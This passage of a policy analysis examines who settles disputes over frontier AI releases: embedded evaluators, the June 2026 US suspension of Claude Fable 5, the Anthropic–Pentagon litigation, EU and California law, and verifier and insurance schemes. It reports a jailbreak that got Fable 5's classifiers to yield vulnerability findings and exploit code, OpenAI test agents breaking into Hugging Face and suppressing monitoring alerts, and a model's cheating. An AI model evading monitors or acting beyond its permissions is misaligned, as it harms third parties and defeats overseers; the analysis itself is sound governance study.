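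Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators can request only the documents they know about, and Von Arx says employees tell them what they are missing.

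OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims at issue.

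Ahmad's argument is somewhat persuasive on the narrow question of whether a checkpoint's reasoning is detectable, which Apollo can test without reading anybody's messages. It is much weaker on whether OpenAI overlooked a warning, because the best evidence of a warning may be the conversation in which somebody ignored it.

OpenAI employees have reason to be careful about informal contact with outsiders. In April 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that the leak in his case was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure, and disputed many of his claims about the company. Whichever account is right, an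 employee who remembers the episode might not want to start a conversation with Apollo. A list of staff approved to talk protects the people on it, but does little for an engineer with a complaint who is not on it.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. It also notes how little time outsiders had to investigate the earlier Hugging Face incident. The three researchers spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's four months should help, but Transluce's six weeks may still be tight for a few models and a large collection of transcripts.

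### Would the auditing proposals change who decides?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposed a more systematic arrangement before any of these contracts existed. An independent party would assess whether a developer is following its own safety framework. This question is narrower than whether a model is safe, and in some ways better suited to an outsider, because the company has already written down the standard. A compliance reviewer could have assessed whether 1.97 counted as two under Anthropic's policy.

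The proposal covers who might conduct a review, what they would examine, how they would judge compliance, when they would do it, how much they would disclose, and how the findings should guide development and deployment. For each question, it offers options ranging from minimal to comprehensive. It lists better compliance and more assurance for people inside and outside the company as expected benefits, and security risks, costs and possible damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks.

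The agreements of autumn 2026 let METR report on Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its commitments. But METR's interpretation of the policy does not override Anthropic's. A compliance review would have the same limitation unless the company agreed in advance to accept the reviewer's interpretation, or at least to treat a model as over the threshold until the two resolved their disagreement.

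*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a fuller scheme. An auditor with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The scheme's four assurance levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, founded an institute to promote such audits.

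On that scale, Transluce's six-week look at selected tests would be near the bottom. METR's position at Anthropic has more in common with the higher levels, since its staff are inside the company and can follow up what they find. It would still fall short of a design meant to withstand deception, because Anthropic can withhold some categories of information and METR may be unable to independently check what is in them.

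The assurance levels measure how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusion, not how much the developer must do about it. An auditor at the highest level could be almost certain that a company's safeguards had failed and still have no more power over the release than SecureBio has at Anthropic's lowest level. However, better audits could make a company that worries about mistaken rulings more willing to accept binding review.

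The industry's usual position is less demanding than either proposal. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has presented outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own. OpenAI says that independent evaluations "supplement" its own under the Preparedness Framework. Outside evaluations add confidence when they agree with internal ones, but if they disagree, OpenAI's leadership decides under the framework and may reject even its own advisory group's recommendation.

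## What happened when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a model's danger?

The evaluators' agreements leave release decisions to Anthropic and OpenAI, but a government can override a company's decision. The US government did so by order in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Officials believed that users could get around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the finding was minor. No neutral body had authority to decide who was right, and the two sides negotiated for 18 days until the government withdrew the order. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, after months of negotiation had failed to settle that dispute.

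### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which was for the public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many harmless requests.

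Testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours in total testing these safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

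Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to the law firm Steptoe, Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with senior officials.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for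 everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

Anthropic's executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* cites a Reuters report that the government wanted an assurance that nobody would use the model to harm US citizens. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users.

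### Four disagreements

The first disagreement was over how serious Amazon's finding was. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards separated a public product from a very capable hacking tool. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily defeat the safeguards, the risk might be large enough that the government would intervene if it came from any other technology. According to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government claimed that the bypass gave Fable 5 Mythos-level abilities. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and said he agreed with the administration.

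Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It believed the technique had bypassed only the outer margin of the safeguards, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, and had enabled routine defensive work.

Anthropic also said that when it tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have. It doesn't show what the technique could have done against harder targets, where Fable 5 should outperform the others. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published comparisons only for the vulnerabilities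 in Amazon's report.

The evidence was also in dispute. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally, so it had to work from a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The danger of publishing a working bypass did not justify withholding it from the company that would have to fix it. The government had decided for itself how much it needed to show, as with the loosely worded security exception in trade law.

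Anthropic thought that withdrawing the model was out of proportion to a narrow jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new model releases. A group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems.

The government's best answer is probably that it could lift a mistaken suspension within weeks, but nobody could reverse a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. It could add that the order restricted only foreigners, and that the suspension became worldwide because Anthropic could not identify them. But nationality was a poor way to judge who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners, the order would have left Fable 5 available to American criminals, who could have used the bypass as easily as anyone abroad.

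### Who ended the dispute, and on what evidence

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. So if Anthropic was right about the rival models, the classifier added little security against the attacks Amazon had demonstrated, though it may have prevented more harmful uses of the technique.

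Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for later models. These commitments should let officials learn of problems sooner, but they don't provide a neutral party to settle future disagreements. Anthropic said it wanted binding rules that applied equally to all the leading developers.

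Some of the technical evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Cybersecurity Dive also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its finding weakened the case for issuing the order as much as it supported lifting it. But strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability, and the reported verdict doesn't address how serious Amazon's finding was.

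CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but CAISI had no power to lift it. An executive order of 2 June had already divided the testing of new models among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Lutnick's letter of withdrawal referred to an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. He said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

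The Commerce Department imposed the restriction, employed the testers, judged the fix and decided when the dispute was over. CAISI could inspect and advise, but Lutnick, who headed one of the parties to the dispute, kept the authority to decide.

The order also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

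### The Pentagon goes to court

In the dispute with the Pentagon, it was Anthropic that said a model was unsafe. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

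Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He told them that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, and he gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

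On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The courts in California and Washington reached opposite results. The comparison below uses the California order and two legal summaries of the Washington ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

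| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot access or change a model after delivery | It can train restrictions into a model before delivery |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
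| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, given the need to act quickly |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguity in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and a colleague suggested that Claude's unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's caution. That unpredictability also supports Anthropic's argument that Claude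 should not fire weapons unsupervised.

Deference also affected how the judges interpreted the evidence. The appeals court gave weight to an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court described what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

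Litigation forced the government to produce its reasons. Its whole rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum, written after the announcements of 27 February. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The Fable 5 order never faced similar scrutiny in litigation.

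Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that the government could now penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

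### Why Anthropic settled one dispute and litigated the other

Anthropic had tried to negotiate with the Pentagon too, and it sued only after Hegseth had carried out his threat. The Fable 5 talks were probably easier because a technical change could satisfy both sides. With the new classifier in place, the government could say it had removed a risk, and Anthropic could still say the risk had been small. The Pentagon dispute was over whether the Pentagon or its supplier should set the limits on military use, which a classifier could not settle. Anthropic told the Pentagon that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and Hegseth regarded the limits as an attempt to control military operations.

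Anthropic also had much less time in June. It waited 171 days for judgment in California, and a new flagship model could lose most of its commercial lead in that time. A judge might have granted temporary relief sooner, but in April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than the needs of a military at war. A judge asked to put Fable 5 back on sale might have reasoned similarly. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a public share offering on 1 June, which gave it another reason to want a quick settlement.

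A lawsuit was also less promising. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, or argued that export controls do not cover the use of an AI model, which Ghaffary and Eastland describe as an open legal question. But it had no public attacks like Hegseth's to support a claim of retaliation. Anthropic called the Fable 5 order a "misunderstanding", which allowed the government to reverse it without admitting a mistake.

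### What a neutral panel could have settled

During the suspension, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complained that the country had "no neutral way to settle" whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. A panel of security specialists could have settled much of that question.

The comparison with rival models was the easiest part for the panel to check. It would have needed Amazon's report, access to the models and perhaps a few days for that. Anthropic had its own first answer on the evening of the order.

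It would have been more useful to test the technique on targets that Mythos 5 could break into but weaker models could not. If Fable 5 had failed, the panel would have had good grounds for calling the bypass minor. Success would have supported the government's fear, however trivial Amazon's examples were. The panel could have run this test without seeing how Anthropic trained the model, so it would have required disclosing fewer company secrets than many safety disputes do.

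Specialists could have measured severity, but they would have needed an agreed scale. Anthropic later proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique might have scored low on added ability, but it might have scored high on ease of use because it seems to have required little skill. Anthropic's initial proposal set out no rule for combining the scores. The choice of rule could decide whether a model stays on sale, and some of the companies drafting the scale would have their own models assessed with it.

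The panel could not have determined how much evidence the government owed Anthropic, because there was no rule on this. If the government had given the panel access to secret material, the panel could at least have checked whether the evidence matched the claim. To help assess proportionality, it could also have estimated how much risk each option removed, such as suspending the model or leaving it available while Anthropic retrained the classifier. Weighing a small chance of a serious attack against the loss to millions of users is a political judgement, unless both sides have agreed beforehand on a standard for the panel to apply.

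Even a narrow answer could have changed the negotiations. If the panel had confirmed by 16 June that the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from GPT-5.5, Lutnick could still have kept the order in force, but he would have had to defend it on other grounds.

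## What do AI laws let independent reviewers decide?

AI laws enacted by late 2026 let independent reviewers look for facts, and some require developers to give them access. But the developer, a government body or a court decides what happens to the model. Similarly, a neutral panel's finding would have left the decision on Fable 5 with Lutnick.

| Law | Who finds the facts | Who decides | What the decision can require | Who hears an appeal |
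|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | The European Commission | Compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines | The EU's General Court, then its Court of Justice |
| California SB 53 | The attorney general, then a court | A judge | Civil penalties | California's appeal courts |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A verifier or auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer | Nothing, as far as the model is concerned | Nobody, since there is no ruling on the model |
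| California law on nuisance and unfair competition | A court, from both sides' evidence | A judge | Changes in business practices; the state is also seeking profits | California's appeal courts |

### The European Union: experts can raise the alarm

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel of outside experts. The Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

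Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or if it thinks a model belongs in the act's stricter category for systemic risk. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The alert must set out facts and reasons. It allows the Commission to use its powers but does not require it to, and the act gives the panel no appeal if the Commission does nothing.

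The Commission can respond by asking the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. The developer has to give them access, which can include source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

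Even if the panel had sent an alert about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and experts appointed by the Commission had found OpenAI's safeguards inadequate, the Commission could have judged the safeguards good enough and left the model on sale. If it had agreed with the experts and restricted the model, OpenAI could have asked the General Court to annul the decision. OpenAI would have had to obey in the meantime unless the court suspended the order.

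The EU courts would have unlimited jurisdiction over any fine the Commission imposed on OpenAI, so they could cancel, reduce or increase it. They would review the Commission's assessment of any danger much less closely, because on complex technical questions they usually check whether the Commission made a manifest error and do not substitute their own view.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The General Court commonly takes more than a year to decide contested cases, so it is unlikely to rule before late 2027 on how much evidence of danger the Commission needs.

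### California: a duty to publish and an option to be audited

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the law (Governor Newsom's office, 2025), so a developer in California is no longer the only judge of whether it has kept its published promises. If a framework set a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and the developer's rate was 1.97, the attorney general could ask a judge whether the developer had crossed it, but the developer would still have written the threshold.

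SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must set the criteria by January 2028, though a later order from Governor Newsom moves that deadline up to May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The agency will also have procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

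The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), imposes nothing comparable on developers. No developer has to hire a verifier before releasing a model, and failing to meet a standard under the act does not by itself create liability. Verifiers must report to the state each year on their methods, funding and governance, but they need not report what they found at a particular company. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". McNerney wrote the bill, so the description is probably reliable.

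AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of a developer's compliance with state law must first join a public register. Auditors must meet independence standards, may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and must give the company a signed report. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. The act's official summary lists no comparable penalty for a developer that gets a bad report and continues as before.

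### What an adverse finding does in law

An adverse finding in California therefore has an indirect effect. If a designated verifier concluded in 2028 that a model's safeguards against bioweapons misuse did not work, the developer could still release the model without breaching SB 813. The developer might be breaching SB 53 if its own framework promised effective safeguards, but only a court could establish that.

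The finding would matter more if somebody was later harmed and sued. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a developer cannot win simply by pointing to an audit. The clause doesn't specify how much weight an adverse result should have, so a judge would decide that under the ordinary rules of evidence. The developer would find it hard to explain a report that had warned of the harm that followed.

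A developer that suspects a problem can therefore avoid a damaging report by not commissioning an audit. Other states have tried to change this incentive. Under Connecticut's new pilot scheme, certification by one of up to five approved verifiers will help a company in court, though it will not shield it completely. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York have laws similar to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual audits from 2028. An audit duty makes it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of a problem, but it does not by itself give the auditor any say over what the developer does next.

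In the EU, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it orders safeguards, and an adverse finding by its appointed experts can provide one. The experts cannot issue the order themselves, but their finding has more legal effect than an adverse audit has under SB 813.

### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

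The two sides agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but disagree about how it reflects on the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

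The claims reportedly rest on California's general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. These laws set broad standards and no capability threshold, so a judge would have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for an AI test. That gives the judge wide discretion, and OpenAI did not have to consent to it.

A court can also compel OpenAI to hand over evidence, which the company's embedded assessors cannot do. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce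 can only publish the refusal, whereas Bonta can ask a judge to order disclosure. OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it defied that order.

Bonta's position also differs from Lutnick's in June because Bonta investigated and accused OpenAI, but a court will decide whether he is right. Separating these roles causes delay. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a trial could be a long way off, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models in question.

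The case may make developers more guarded, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. It would be unreasonable to ignore such evidence, but other companies will notice that OpenAI's openness helped the state build a case.

### A shutdown power for California

Newsom asked for stronger laws in September, and the resulting report came out the same week as the lawsuit. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies the design of legal systems for AI. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.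 It also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Verifiers would need a state licence. They would turn the standards into tests, assess models continuously and report their unredacted findings to regulators. This reporting would fix a weakness of SB 813, under which the state might never see a bad result. Officials might also assign evaluators to companies, so that developers no longer chose their own.

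State officials would hold the power to stop a model under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Their order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed.

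The Fable 5 order would probably have been hard to justify under those rules. Minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find are not compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and retraining a classifier while the model stayed online would have been less restrictive than a worldwide suspension.

The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators cannot act on them until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Early supporters stressed different parts. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", while Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomes progress on issues like independent evaluation. Independent evaluation is also the part that Anthropic had already accepted voluntarily, though one polite statement is weak evidence of the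 company's priorities.

### Should the last word belong to government?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, would keep every binding decision with the federal government. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a law for developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations and spent $100 million on training in a year. The government could delegate to an examiner the technical question of whether a developer is following its own safety framework, but ARI would never delegate the question of whether the framework is good enough, because the answer shapes public policy.

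Government examiners would carry out all assessments at first. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, the government and one verifier chosen by the developer would assess each type of risk. Later, two verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. A marked difference between two assessments would prompt a review. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

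ARI also wants an emergency power, but unlike California's, it would put the burden of going to court on the government. A federal order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the Commerce Department, which sent its letter about Fable 5 on a Friday, would have had to go to a judge by Monday to keep its order in force, and it could not have relied on a verbal description of the bypass for long.

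ARI's blueprint also says, less prominently, that development or deployment should halt while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. This may matter more in practice, because it answers a question that OpenAI and METR left open: who bears the risk until the dispute is resolved. But the blueprint doesn't specify who can start such a dispute. If a private verifier can, then it can temporarily block a flagship model, even though ARI insists that the government "alone imposes every binding consequence".

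### Or to licensed private regulators?

Hadfield's "regulatory markets" proposal would give private bodies a larger role. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has argued for a similar scheme. Supporters think that government agencies understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules cannot keep up with it. They expect private regulators to compete to develop better methods.

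The usual objection is that verifiers may compete to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the legal research organisation LawAI, argues that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has an incentive that conflicts with high standards. It makes the same objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, where the bill for AI output was $400,000.

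Who chooses the verifier could matter even if all verifiers were honest. As a rough illustration, suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others. If the state assigns one at random, the flaw gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can quietly consult all five and use any that clears the model, the flaw gets through about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If the state then assigns a second verifier at random from the other four, and both must approve, that falls to about 8%. Real verifiers would use similar methods and tend to miss the same flaws, so the true differences would be smaller. A second verifier would also raise the number of false alarms.

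### Or to insurers?

The AI Frontiers article proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike a paid verifier, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to examine the model carefully. It could charge more for a model with weak safeguards, insist on better ones, or refuse to insure it. If the law required insurance before release, refusal by every insurer would block the model without any official having to decide that it was dangerous.

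Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the disasters that the California report is about. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $2 billion, the expected damage is $50 million but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million. It would therefore price the release as if the danger were a 25th of its real size. Raising the limit would help, but only up to what the insurance industry could pay. Insurers also have little experience of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood.

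### Mandatory review with and without a veto

A review can be compulsory without being binding. In May 2026, the White House was considering a federal review of new models, but one option would not necessarily have let officials block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment because the law demands it, and that assessors can find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done only for show. Both could be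 right, since a law that requires testing for a named danger to a stated standard leaves less room for a token effort than a law that only requires an audit.

An evaluator without a veto can still be useful if it reports to somebody who has one. Under the California proposal, verifiers would send complete findings to the state, which could shut the model down. If verifiers had the veto themselves, developers would put much more pressure on them when a flagship model could be blocked, and the verifiers' mistakes would bind people who had no way to vote them out.

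A power to block releases can also do damage if nobody knows the standard. Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional) that the June 2026 executive order, which set up a nominally voluntary federal testing programme, in practice required developers to get permission to release a model. Officials had no published test for a model to pass, so he expected them to refuse every request until they had one. OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6 was restricted, which fits his account, but the later general release shows that the refusals did not last.

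### What compulsion changes

Once a law requires review, a developer no longer asks only whether review is worth having. It also has to consider the cost of refusing. In the earlier inequality, a company accepted review if B > pL + d. With a penalty F for refusing, and a chance e that the authorities impose it, the condition becomes

B + eF > pL + d

The company with the flagship model stood to gain 30 from review but expected to lose 61, so it refused. It now accepts if the expected penalty for refusing, eF, is more than 31. If the authorities punish only half of all refusals, the penalty has to exceed 62.

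The size of the penalty therefore matters a lot. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, which a leading developer might treat as a business expense. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion, and the Commission can also take the model off the market. A developer could still avoid the Commission's demands by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

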